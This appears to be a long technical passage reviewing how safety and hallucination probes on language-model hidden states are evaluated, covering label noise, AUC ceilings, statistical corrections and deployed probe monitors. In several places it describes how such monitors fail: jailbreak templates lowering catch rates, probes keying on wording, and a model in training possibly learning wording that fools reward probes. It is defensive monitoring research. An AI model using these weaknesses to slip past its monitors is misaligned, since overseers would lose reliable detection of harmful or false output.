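Short answers are attractive training data because they are easy to label. Obeso and colleagues tested whether these answers can replace annotated long responses. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B with either short TriviaQA answers, where the label covers only the answer itself, or long responses labelled by Claude Sonnet 4. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

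On long responses, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 AUC below those trained on long responses, and adding more short answers to the training data did not close the gap. On short answers, the probes trained on long responses were behind by less than 0.05.

This experiment changes the text and the labels together, so we can't tell which matters more. Long responses contain many kinds of detail, in contexts that trivia answers never have. The labels may matter too. Sonnet 4 also labelled the long test responses, which could favour the probe trained on its labels. The gap is smaller on the TriviaQA test, which uses an answer key. Relabelling a few hundred long test responses by hand would show how much of the 0.10 gap remains.

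### Reading tokens that the probe never trained on

Many probes are trained on only one position, usually the last token of the user's prompt, but can then be run on every token. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes read prompts, not responses, and were trained on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests.

At the last token, the probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests. When Doda wrapped the same requests in jailbreak templates, the probes caught between 64% and 87%. They also flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless XSTest prompts that only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

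Doda then searched for the original request in the 696 jailbreaks that the probes had missed, and found it in 279. In all 279, the probe fired somewhere within the request. For Llama-3.1-8B, the highest score inside the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174. Doda concludes that the evidence is visible earlier in the prompt and lost by the end.

But taking the highest score over all tokens flags 100% of both the jailbreaks and the XSTest prompts. On Llama, the highest score in a harmless XSTest prompt also averages 0.998. A high score inside the harmful request is therefore weak evidence that the probe has detected anything there. It would be better to compare the request's score with that of a harmless stretch of the same length from the same prompt.

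The problem probably comes more from the training than from taking the maximum score. The probe was not trained on hidden states from the middle of a prompt, so nothing in its training kept the scores there low. The four probes in the *SingProbe Technical Report* were trained on every response token. They also use the highest score, yet each flagged only about 0.01% of responses on five sets of harmless questions. Those questions, mostly about mathematics, programming and general knowledge, are much easier than XSTest, but the difference in results is still very large.

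Doda's own remedy uses all the hidden states in the prompt. It fits two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moves between a few unobserved states, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. The score of a prompt with T tokens is

(log p_harm − log p_benign)/T

where the two probabilities are those that the models assign to the prompt's hidden states. This caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest, with no more than one label per prompt in training. It scores the prompt as a whole, so it doesn't locate the request. An ordinary linear probe trained on every token would be the natural rival, and Doda didn't include one.

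### Probes that learn the wording

A probe's scores can also peak on words that merely accompany harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence of this in probes that read the last token of a prompt. Within one pair of datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate, while a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate.

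That comparison shows that wording is enough to solve the task, but not that the probes rely on it. A second experiment tests whether they do. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o rephrased them, the probes classified at least 83% as harmless. The probes had largely learned the form of the requests.

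Probes trained on one collection of harmful requests also transferred badly, catching between 0% and 43% of those in two other collections. This is partly because the harmful requests and ordinary instructions in the training data differ in style as well as content. Without harmless requests in the harmful style, training can't separate style from content. The Sing Team's pairs of harmful and harmless prompts are meant to supply such requests.

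These results concern whole prompts, and token labels don't automatically solve the problem. A probe for false names could learn that surnames in reference lists are usually invented. Its score would then peak inside the labelled spans even if it couldn't tell a false name from a real one. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to look for this in probes that identify relations, such as who was born where. The method ranks tokens by how much they contribute to the probe's prediction and by how typical they are of the predicted relation, then correlates the two rankings. The same calculation would work for safety probes. A high correlation wouldn't prove that a probe relies on the words, since words that are actually harmful can also be typical of harm, but the rankings would show which tokens to replace in a follow-up test.

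### Missing controls

*Try training token-level probes* describes a simple control that the experiment lacks, which is to shift all the labels by one token and train again. The direction of the shift matters. In the false answer "Analyzing seismic waves, geology is the study of earthquakes", the label belongs on "geology".

The label can be moved from "geology" to the next word, "is", where the hidden state can still encode that the previous word was wrong. If a probe learns this label just as well, the sharp peak on "geology" reflects where the annotator put the label and doesn't show that the model represents the error most clearly at that word.

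Moving the label one word earlier puts it on "waves". The true and false answers are identical up to that word, and Claude wrote both, so Qwen's hidden state there can't indicate which one will follow. A probe could still reach a high token AUC by detecting that an answer is about to come. Its AUC would show how much of the original probe's AUC could come from the sentence pattern alone.

More importantly, none of these experiments trains probes on different kinds of token label for the same responses. One could take a few thousand responses, label each with error spans, an onset and forecasts from sampled continuations, then train one probe on each kind of token label and another on response labels alone. Scoring every probe against all three kinds of token label would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the text. The test labels should come from people or from a model that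 didn't label the training data. Training each probe with several random seeds would show whether a difference of 0.01 is real.

The same design should include a classifier that is given only the words and their positions. If it scores nearly as well as the probes, the labels in the test responses can be predicted from the wording, and the test set needs more pairs in which the same words are true in one response and false in another.

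## How label errors limit what a measured accuracy can show

A probe can average out scattered mistakes in its training labels, but mistakes in the test labels change its measured score no matter how large the test set is.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of label errors. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers that models wrote from supplied documents, each with a response label based on several people's votes. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to detect unfaithful answers, then flipped a random 15% of the labels in either the training data or the test data.

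| Labels | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.727 | 0.663 |
| 15% flipped in training | 0.732 | 0.631 |
| 15% flipped in testing | 0.605 | 0.620 |

Flips in the training data cost 0.03 in F1 and nothing in accuracy. Flips in the test data take 0.12 off the measured accuracy of an unchanged detector. Part of that drop may come from the threshold, which the researchers chose to maximize F1. For detectors that simply answer yes or no, we can predict the effect. If a detector's true accuracy is a and a share r of the test labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is

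a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

One language-model judge had an accuracy of 0.738 on the clean labels. The formula predicts an accuracy of 0.667 after the flips, and the measured accuracy was 0.656.

A probe can't average out errors in its training labels that follow a pattern, because it can learn the pattern. TRIVIA+ provides mixed evidence on how much this matters. The researchers also trained the Mistral detector on three sets of labels whose systematic errors came from a language model or from annotators who disagreed with the final vote. These labels lowered F1 about as much as the random flips did, but they also lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.04, which the random flips didn't.

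Rathi and Radford describe their token labels for medical text as "noisy in systematic ways" and don't expect a good classifier to match them perfectly. Their best classifier disagrees with the labels on 11% of tokens, and in some of those cases the classifier may be right.

Rathi and Radford also randomly flipped labels in their classifier's final output, which determines which tokens a new language model can learn from. They found that even a small increase in errors made their data filtering much less effective. No later step averages these errors out, so we can infer little from this result about noise in a probe's training labels. The flips more closely resemble mistakes by a probe that a system acts on directly.

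### What random label errors do to an AUC

Let α be the share of wrong labels among the items marked positive, and β the share among the items marked negative. AUC compares a random item marked positive with a random item marked negative, so label errors can pair two items of the same class or swap the positive and the negative. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.05 and the probe's true AUC is 0.9. There are four kinds of pair, depending on whether each of the two labels is correct.

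| Marked positive is really | Marked negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the marked positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.9 |
| positive | positive | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.5 |
| negative | negative | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.5 |
| negative | positive | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives a measured AUC of 0.80. If we write A for the true AUC, the general sum is

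(1 − α)(1 − β)·A + [(1 − α)β + α(1 − β)]·½ + αβ·(1 − A)

and it simplifies to

AUC_observed − ½ = (1 − α − β)(AUC_true − ½)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this result. The proof assumes that, among items with the same true label, the wrongly labelled ones have the same distribution of scores as the rest. I will call such errors independent of the score, although they can be more common in one class than in the other.

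Under this assumption, noisy test labels move every probe's score closer to 0.5 but don't change the probes' ranking. In the example, a true difference of 0.04 between two probes shrinks to 0.03. Menon and colleagues give evidence that AUC and balanced error (the average of the false positive rate and the miss rate) are essentially the only common measures with this property. With F1, the probe that scores best on noisy labels may not be the best one.

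The same result helps explain why training on noisy labels can still produce a good ranking, although the noise multiplies the guaranteed limit on the loss of AUC by 1/(1 − α − β). *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends guarantees of this kind to some cases where the error rate varies from item to item.

Audits usually report a different pair of numbers, the share f of true negatives that an annotator wrongly flags and the share m of true positives that it misses. If π is the base rate, meaning the true share of positives, then

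α = (1 − π)f / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

β = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Because positive tokens are rare, annotators' false flags lower AUC far more than their misses do. Suppose 5.6% of words are hallucinated, the rate annotators marked in RAGTruth. If an annotator wrongly flags 1% of the good words, 14% of the flagged words are good (α = 0.14), and even a perfect detector would score only 0.93. If the annotator instead misses half of the hallucinated words, they make up 3% of the unflagged words (β = 0.03), and a perfect detector would score 0.99. A high token AUC is therefore compatible with labels that miss half the errors. Such misses would show up in precision, because about half of a perfect detector's flags would be counted as false alarms.

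### A ceiling for the hallucination probes

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that labelling errors create a "performance ceiling", and we can estimate it from their audit. Among the spans that the annotating model extracted, it labelled every planted error correctly and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the true entities. So m and β are 0, f is 0.158, and we still need only the base rate to estimate the ceiling.

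| True share of false entities | Share the annotator would flag | α | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible recall at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 0.39 | 0.81 | 65% |
| 35% | 45% | 0.23 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 50% | 58% | 0.14 | 0.93 | 88% |

The best probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUC of 0.90 and a recall of 72% on LongFact, both above the ceiling for a base rate of 20%. With an AUC of 0.90 and that base rate, the formula gives a true AUC of 1.16, which is impossible. On the 224 responses that a second model relabelled, the 70B probe scored 0.933 even against the original labels, slightly above the ceiling for a base rate of 50%. At least one of the assumptions must be wrong, or the probe scored this high by chance on a small sample.

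A higher base rate could explain the LongFact result, but it would have to be at least 40%, and the annotator would then have flagged about half of everything it extracted. Counting the labels in the released dataset would show whether it did. In Goodfire's similar data, which used a different writing model and annotator, 34.5% of entities were not labelled as supported. If 15.8% of the true entities there were wrongly flagged and no false ones were missed, the base rate would be (0.345 − 0.158)/0.842, or about 22%. That gives a ceiling of 0.82, so the two datasets would have to differ a lot for the base rate to explain the LongFact result.

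The annotator might also make fewer mistakes on natural responses than in the audit. At a base rate of 20%, an AUC of 0.90 is possible only if the rate of false flags is below 6%. People who checked 50 of the natural labels disagreed with 8. With false flags below 6% and no misses, we would expect only two or three disagreements. Some of the eight may have been errors the annotator missed or mistakes by the people checking, but this check gives little support for a much lower error rate.

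The remaining explanation is that the label errors are not independent of the probe's scores. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entities are false, and the annotator flags all of them along with 126 of the 800 true ones. A perfect detector gives the 200 false entities the same high score and all the others the same low score, so its measured AUC is 0.81. A second probe has learned to imitate the annotator, and gives the high score to all 326 flagged entities and the low score to the rest. Its true AUC is 0.92, but its measured AUC is 1, far above the perfect detector's.

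Label errors can depend on the probe's score even if the probe hasn't learned to imitate the annotator. A true but obscure detail is hard for an annotator to confirm and hard for a language model to remember. If the probe responds to the model's uncertainty, it will give such details high scores even if it has never seen the annotator's labels. This seems to me the most likely explanation for at least part of the gap. It also fits the probes' good results on TriviaQA, where answers are checked against an answer key.

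We can work out how strong the dependence must be. When β is 0,

AUC_observed = (1 − α)·A₁ + α·A₂

where A₁ is the chance that a false entity outscores a true one that the annotator passed, and A₂ is the chance that a wrongly flagged true entity does. Independence means that A₂ is 0.5. At a base rate of 20%, an AUC of 0.90 requires A₂ to be at least 0.75 even if the probe separates the false entities perfectly. A person could test this by checking a few hundred flagged entities and comparing the scores of those that turn out to be true with the scores of true entities that the annotator passed.

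### How far dependent errors can move a score

TRIVIA+ shows how much the kind of error in the test labels matters. The few-shot judge in the table is a language model given a labelling prompt with three examples of earlier mistakes. One set of noisy test labels comes from the same prompt without the examples.

| Test labels | Few-shot judge, F1 | Few-shot judge, accuracy | Fine-tuned Mistral, F1 | Fine-tuned Mistral, accuracy |
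|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 0.692 | 0.738 | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Language model's labels | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.708 | 0.685 |
| All dissenting labels of selected annotators | 0.682 | 0.716 | 0.664 | 0.716 |
| Randomly chosen dissenting labels | 0.636 | 0.684 | 0.612 | 0.665 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.605 |

The language model's labels match the human labels 75% of the time. If the language model's errors were independent of the judge's, scoring the judge against these labels would lower its measured accuracy to about 0.62. Its measured accuracy instead rises to 0.93, because the language model and the judge make nearly the same mistakes. Even the Mistral detector, a different model trained on human labels, has a higher F1 but lower accuracy when scored against the language model's labels instead of the human ones.

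Labels from dissenting annotators lower the scores less than randomly flipped labels do. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that people disagree mostly about hard cases, where a detector is also often wrong, so some of its mistakes match the mistaken labels. A random flip usually affects an easy case that the detector had right. The random-error formula can therefore be too pessimistic even when the labels come from people.

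To distinguish these situations, an audit has to record the probe's score on each item the annotator got wrong, as well as the annotator's error rate.

### Boundaries, missed errors and long spans

Token labels have some weaknesses that whole-response labels don't. The most common errors are at span boundaries, and these are never independent of position. Suppose every real error is ten words long and annotators always include one extra word on each side. Two of every 12 positive labels are then wrong, so α is 0.17 and the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.92. A probe that also gives high scores to the extra words would exceed this ceiling, so a less precise probe would score higher on the test.

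We can avoid this by not scoring the one or two words on each side of every boundary. This also works for the onset of harm, where a label may start at the beginning of a sentence that becomes harmful only at its end. But when a probe reacts slightly too early or too late, its errors also fall on these words, so it's better to publish the scores with and without them.

Errors that the annotator missed count as correct text in training and are left out of testing. Obeso and colleagues argue that the lower weight on unmarked tokens in training keeps the penalty small when the probe flags one of these errors.

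The annotator extracted 80.6% of the planted errors. If it extracts the same share of natural errors and the probe catches 72% of the ones it extracts, the probe catches between 58% and 78% of all errors, depending on whether it catches none or all of the errors the annotator missed. The lower half of this range seems more likely to me, since an error that looks unremarkable to the annotator may also leave a weaker trace in the hidden states.

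Scoring a span by its highest token score also favours long spans. If a probe gives tokens independent random scores, a span of n tokens outscores one of k tokens with probability n/(n + k). If false entities were all eight tokens long and true ones all five, this random probe would have an AUC of 8/13, or about 0.62.

Span lengths may well differ, because Obeso and colleagues' annotator often marks a whole phrase when the error lies in a relation between real entities. A simple control is to score each span by its number of tokens alone and report the AUC. Comparing only spans of equal length would remove the effect of length.

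Testing whether the probe peaks in the right place within a span requires a person to mark the decisive token, such as the last digits of a wrong year, in a sample of spans and count how often the probe peaks there. The false positive rate on ordinary words between the spans is also worth reporting, since users will see those alarms.

### Tokens from one response are not separate tests

A test set of 200 responses with 200 tokens each has 40,000 token labels, but they aren't independent. If the model misunderstood the question, for example, the probe may score every token of the answer too high. Hossain and colleagues' formula for judges with correlated errors also applies to the tokens of a response. If the correlation ρ between errors within a response is only 0.1, the 40,000 tokens are worth about 1,900 independent ones, and the true margin of error is 4.6 times as wide as one calculated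 by treating the tokens as independent.

Resampling whole responses gives a sound margin of error without estimating ρ. We draw 200 responses at random from the 200, allowing repeats, keep all the tokens of each one drawn, and compute the AUC. We repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two probes, we compute both AUCs on each draw and look at the spread of the difference. Responses that share an opening, as some pairs in SingStreamBench do, should be drawn together.

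This interval accounts only for chance variation in which responses ended up in the test, not for errors in the labels. With more responses from the same annotator, the interval narrows around the AUC measured against that annotator's labels, which may be far from the AUC measured against the correct labels.

### Correcting the training penalty

If we know the error rates f and m, we can change the training penalty so that the mistakes cancel on average. Natarajan and colleagues worked out such a correction in 2013. For a probe that gives a score p, with CE as the cross-entropy, the corrected penalties are

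for an item marked positive: [(1 − f)·CE(1, p) − m·CE(0, p)] / (1 − f − m)

for an item marked negative: [(1 − m)·CE(0, p) − f·CE(1, p)] / (1 − f − m)

With the audit's values for extracted entities, the penalty for a flagged entity stays the same, and the penalty for a supported one becomes (CE(0, p) − 0.158·CE(1, p))/0.842. Of the true entities, 84.2% have the right label and 15.8% are wrongly flagged. In the average over all true entities, the adjustment cancels the penalty from the wrong flags, leaving CE(0, p), the same as with correct labels.

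A simpler alternative is to train as usual and move the threshold. Menon and colleagues cite the rule for plain accuracy, which is to flag an item if its predicted probability of a positive label exceeds

(1 − m + f)/2

An entity with an even chance of being false has a 0.58 probability of getting a positive label. It gets one 50% of the time because it is false, and another 7.9% of the time by mistake.

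Both corrections assume that the same error rates apply to every item of a class. An annotator that wrongly flags half of all page numbers and hardly any capital cities may still average 15.8%, and the corrected penalty would be wrong for both. If the assumption holds, training without correction can already rank items well, so the correction mainly fixes the probabilities and the threshold. The corrected penalty for a supported entity can also fall without limit as p approaches 0. A large network could reduce its training loss this way by fitting individual examples, so the method is safer with a linear probe and a lot of data.

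### Estimating the truth from several annotators

With several annotators, we can estimate their error rates without knowing any true labels. A model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 gives each annotator a separate miss rate and false-flag rate. The procedure starts from something like a majority vote, estimates each annotator's rates by comparing their labels with it, and then recalculates the probability that each item is positive, giving more weight to more reliable annotators. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates converge. For TRIVIA+, the researchers used this model to find weak annotators and removed them before the second round of labelling.

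Suppose 20% of entities are false. Annotators A and B each flag 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones, while C flags 60% and 5%. If A and B flag an entity and C doesn't, the odds that it is false are

(0.2/0.8) × (0.8/0.1) × (0.8/0.1) × (0.4/0.95) = 6.7

which is a probability of 87%. This calculation assumes that the annotators make their mistakes independently. If A and B are two versions of the same model and always agree, B adds nothing, the odds fall to 0.84 and the probability is 46%. The procedure can't detect this by itself. It would take the constant agreement between A and B as a sign that both are reliable.

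Human annotators also share mistakes. In training for TRIVIA+, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If two people with the same individual accuracy made independent mistakes on a yes-or-no question, they would be right 92% of the time when they agreed. The TRIVIA+ annotators chose among four labels, so independent mistakes should have matched even less often.

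Min and colleagues fit the annotators' weights to reference labels. This protects against mistakes that most annotators share, but the combined labels then depend on the reference labels being correct.

### Combining many cheap labels with a few good ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of trusted labels to correct an estimate based on a large set of less trusted ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with older methods.

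Suppose a probe has flagged one entity in each of 2,000 responses, and we want its precision, the share of these entities that are really false. A language model labels all 2,000, and a person checks a random 200 of them. In those 200, the model calls 140 entities false and the person calls 116 false. The model has wrongly condemned 28 and missed 4, so its rate is too high by 24/200, or 0.12. In the other 1,800, the model calls 66% false. The corrected estimate is

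0.66 − 0.12 = 0.54

The variance of the estimate has two parts, one for each set. The differences between the two labels in the checked set have a variance of 32/200 − 0.12², or 0.146, so the total is

0.66 × 0.34/1,800 + 0.146/200 = 0.00085

The square root is 0.029, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.06. The table compares this result with four other ways of using the same labels.

| Method | Estimated precision | 95% margin |
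|---|---|---|
| Model's labels on the 1,800 alone | 0.66 | ±0.02 |
| Person's 200 labels alone | 0.58 | ±0.07 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.54 | ±0.06 |
| The same with a tuned weight | 0.55 | ±0.05 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.52 | ±0.08 |

The model's labels give the narrowest margin around the wrong number. The tuned version uses the model's labels only as far as they have proved informative:

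person's rate + λ × (model's rate on the 1,800 − model's rate on the 200)

In this example the best λ is 0.66, and the estimate is 0.58 + 0.66 × (0.66 − 0.70). This estimate is about as precise as one based on 340 labels by the person alone. If the model's labels were worthless, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would be about as precise as one based on the person's 200 labels.

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates f and m from the checked items and solves for the true rate:

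(model's rate − f)/(1 − f − m)

I used it above to estimate the base rate in Goodfire's data. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples it is less precise than prediction-powered inference, and here its margin is wider than the margin from the person's labels alone. Its advantage is that it can be used when nobody has checked a sample of the text in question, because f and m can come from an earlier audit, as they did for Goodfire's data. But then we have to assume that the annotator makes mistakes at the same rate on that text as on the audited text.

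Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about the annotator's errors, so it works even if those errors depend on the probe's scores. But it requires the 200 items to be a random sample. If the person skips entities that are hard to look up, the correction will leave out the cases where the model is most often wrong. The method also treats the person's labels as the truth, and its margins assume independent items, which is why the example has one entity per response.

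The formulas above estimate an average, such as precision, while an AUC compares pairs of items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026), which extends the approach to evaluating classifiers.

Measuring recall requires checking whole responses, because a sample of extracted entities contains none of the errors that the annotator failed to extract. Someone has to read a random set of responses from beginning to end, mark every error and count how many the probe caught.

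## Testing a probe by what happens when it acts

It is much easier to check whether a short answer is right or a finished response is harmful than to mark every error in a text. If a probe's score makes a system stop, change or reward a response, we can compare the results with what the model produces without the probe. This shows whether the probe is useful without requiring token labels.

### Stopping before a wrong answer

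Obeso and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. Their system checks the probe's score at every token. If any score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer and replaces it with an admission such as "I don't know".

Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempts about 80% of the questions and gets fewer than 30% of those right. With a lower threshold, it attempts fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. However, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also loses about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues consider impractical.

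Suppose the model attempts 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 240 right and 560 wrong. If the probe stops half of the right answers and three quarters of the wrong ones, 120 right and 140 wrong answers remain, and accuracy rises from 30% to 46%. Stopping answers at random would leave it at 30%, so this rise shows that the probe's scores help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

A gain in accuracy doesn't show that the probe reacts to the incorrect word in the answer, because a probe that recognized obscure topics in the question and fired on the answer's first token would also raise accuracy. Repeating the test with a probe that reads only the question would show how much the answer's tokens add.

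### False alarms while the model writes freely

A probe that stops responses must also leave harmless ones alone. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, each of the four probes compared flagged about 0.01% of the larger model Ling-3.0-flash's answers to five sets of harmless questions. All of SingProbe's flags came from one set of everyday instructions, where it flagged 0.07% of responses. With the smaller model, Ling-3.0-tiny, SingProbe flagged 0.04% of answers on average.

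The four probes have the same false alarm rate but different token AUCs, so this test doesn't distinguish probes that locate harm well from those that do so less well, and a probe that never fired would score even higher on it.

The choice of questions matters much more. Depending on the version, Alibaba's guardrail *PGuard* flags 0.1% to 0.3% of responses in Alpaca, a set of simple instructions. On OR-Bench, whose harmless questions sound dangerous, it flags 7% to 12%. It flags 4% to 5% of responses in WildChat, which contains real conversations, but some of those flags may be right.

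To test whether SingProbe catches harm in freely written text, the Sing Team compared it with three other detectors and scored each of the four against the majority vote of the other three. SingProbe had the highest average F1 on the larger model, 0.65 against 0.60 for the runner-up, but the lowest on the smaller model, 0.47. The labels differed slightly between detectors because each detector's own vote was left out, and making the same mistakes as the others would have raised a detector's score.

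Factual questions with answer keys give firmer labels. On seven sets of such questions, SingProbe's scores separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73 for the larger model. The AUC ranged from 0.86 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, to 0.49, no better than guessing, on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

### Using the score to choose between continuations

A probe can be useful even when it fires on safe text. The Sing Team collected 500 questions, each with the safe opening of a response, and recorded SingProbe's score at the opening's last token. The model then wrote eight continuations of each opening. A separate classifier judged about 2% of the continuations unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, 43% in the group with the highest, and 12% overall.

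Under onset labels, high scores on these openings would count as false alarms. The scores are good forecasts, but the probe could be making them from the question alone, since some questions are more dangerous than others.

A second experiment partly controls for this. The team chose 16 openings that had led to both safe and unsafe continuations and sampled 24 different 64-token passages after each. It recorded the score at the end of each passage and sampled eight continuations from there. Discarding the half of the passages with the highest scores cut the share of unsafe continuations from about 76% to 53%. That means about 99% of the continuations from the discarded half were unsafe, so discarding a different half could hardly have lowered the share further.

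The probe must therefore react to more than the question, unless the differences between the 16 openings explain most of the result. But a response can become harmful within 64 tokens, so the probe may have detected harm that was already there. In that case, nearly every continuation would be unsafe too.

### Stepping in for a few dozen tokens

The same team built SingProbe-Med for a medical model with 100 billion parameters. SingProbe-Med changes how the model chooses its next tokens when the probe signals a risk. One of its four signals estimates whether the response is heading towards a harmful conclusion, and another estimates whether an error is likely within the next 32 tokens.

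When the system steps in, it consults a copy of the model trained to make medical errors. If s is the original model's logit for a possible next token and r is the copy's, the new logit is

(1 + α)·s − α·r

The system chooses only among tokens that the original model ranks highly. Suppose the original model gives the doses "5" and "50" logits of 2.0 and 2.2, and the copy gives them 1.0 and 3.0. With α = 3, the new logits are 5.0 and −0.2, so "5" is now much more likely than "50".

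The team compared responses to the same prompts with and without the intervention. The intervention either continued until a release condition was met or lasted at most 64 tokens.

| Change in the response's rating | Until release | At most 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then safe or uncertain | 25.0% | 24.3% |
| Wrong, then safe | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Safe, then wrong or uncertain | 1.8% | 2.5% |

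*Each percentage is a share of the responses that had the first rating without the intervention.*

We can also use these figures to estimate how often the system intervened. Where it did, the longer intervention changed the ratings of 30.3% of wrong responses and 6.8% of safe ones. If responses where it didn't intervene kept their ratings, the system intervened on about 83% of wrong responses and 27% of safe ones. The low rate of damage is therefore due in large part to how mild the intervention was, since the probe often fired on safe responses.

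The 64-token version provides some evidence about the probe's timing, because an intervention that started hundreds of tokens before the error would end too soon to affect that error directly. But an early change can redirect the rest of a response, and the 64-token version also used a stronger α than the longer one. Starting the same 64-token intervention at random points would show how much the probe's timing contributes.

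The team also tested the intervention on general benchmarks. Leaving it on all the time lowered the model's score on competition mathematics from 66.7 to 60.0, while SingProbe-Med never triggered it on those problems, so the score didn't change. A probe could achieve this just by distinguishing mathematics problems from medical ones.

### What developers of production probes report

Google has used its findings to deploy probes in Gemini, its family of models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the user's input, and each training input has a single label. Security experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless security questions, while Google generated the longer conversations synthetically.

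The probe that Google selected for further tests computes a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and uses the highest. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over the whole input and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
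| Very long harmless inputs flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The main results contain no token-level ground truth, but the test with very long inputs nearly provides it. Google placed a harmful request before, after or within a large amount of code, so the request's position is known. The selected probe catches nearly all these inputs and rarely flags long harmless ones, so it probably reacts to the request itself. The surrounding code could also help the probe detect an attack, because Google chose code related to the request. But if that were the main signal, the averaging probe should have caught more than 1% of the attacks. Checking whether the highest-scoring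 run of ten tokens falls inside the request would show whether the probe reacts to the request, without requiring new labels.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also uses a probe to decide which exchanges a larger classifier should examine. Anthropic judges the system mainly by how well it resists jailbreaks, how rarely it refuses ordinary users and how much compute it uses. These tests show whether the system stops the right exchanges, but not whether the probe's scores peak on the right tokens. The softmax-weighted loss also lets the probe train without token labels.

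PGuard uses finer labels for training than for testing. Annotators label segments of a text, and training applies each label to selected positions near the segment's end. The tests use one label per question or response. Even on FineHarm, which has word-level labels, PGuard reports only an F1 for whole responses.

Alibaba also tested PGuard with a second classifier that reviews whatever PGuard flags. On a set of jailbreak attempts, this raised the F1 for responses from 90.5% to 92.7%. The precision and recall figures fit a test with 22 harmful responses, of which PGuard caught 19 with one false alarm. If so, the whole improvement comes from removing the false alarm. The second classifier can't recover the three harmful responses that PGuard missed, because PGuard didn't flag them for review.

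### Probes as training rewards

Prasad and colleagues used hallucination probes to train Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in a response, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores form part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by writing text that the frozen copy represents differently, rather than just by changing its own hidden states. It could still learn wording that fools the probes.

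On 999 held-out prompts, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Inserting the corrections into the response made the text that followed more accurate, which contributed 35 points, and the corrections and retractions themselves contributed 13. The system sampled 32 versions of each correction or retraction and used the reward probes to choose one.

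The insertion effect doesn't depend entirely on the training. When the untrained model wrote the corrections, inserting them still reduced later hallucinations by 24.9%. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the corrections make the model more cautious. If that is the main reason, corrections in the wrong places might work nearly as well. Inserting the same number of corrections at randomly chosen claims would test this.

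Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search judged the results, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. The probes could therefore have learned to reward corrections that Gemini wrongly accepts. This risk arises whenever the same annotator labels a probe's training and test data. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand, which reduces the risk. A stronger test would have people look up a random sample of claims from each response without knowing which model wrote it.

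The trained model made about as many factual claims per response as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it wasn't just saying less. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, too small a drop to explain a 58% reduction. In 1,000 comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's response 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though one general-knowledge test fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

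The experiment also shows how a probe performs in use. The probe that classifies claims had an AUC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini had marked. When the first probe located the claims instead and the threshold was fixed, the two probes together caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were correct. The system then properly corrected or retracted 58% of the hallucinations caught, which is about 32 of every 100 hallucinations overall.

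### Stopping early for the wrong reason

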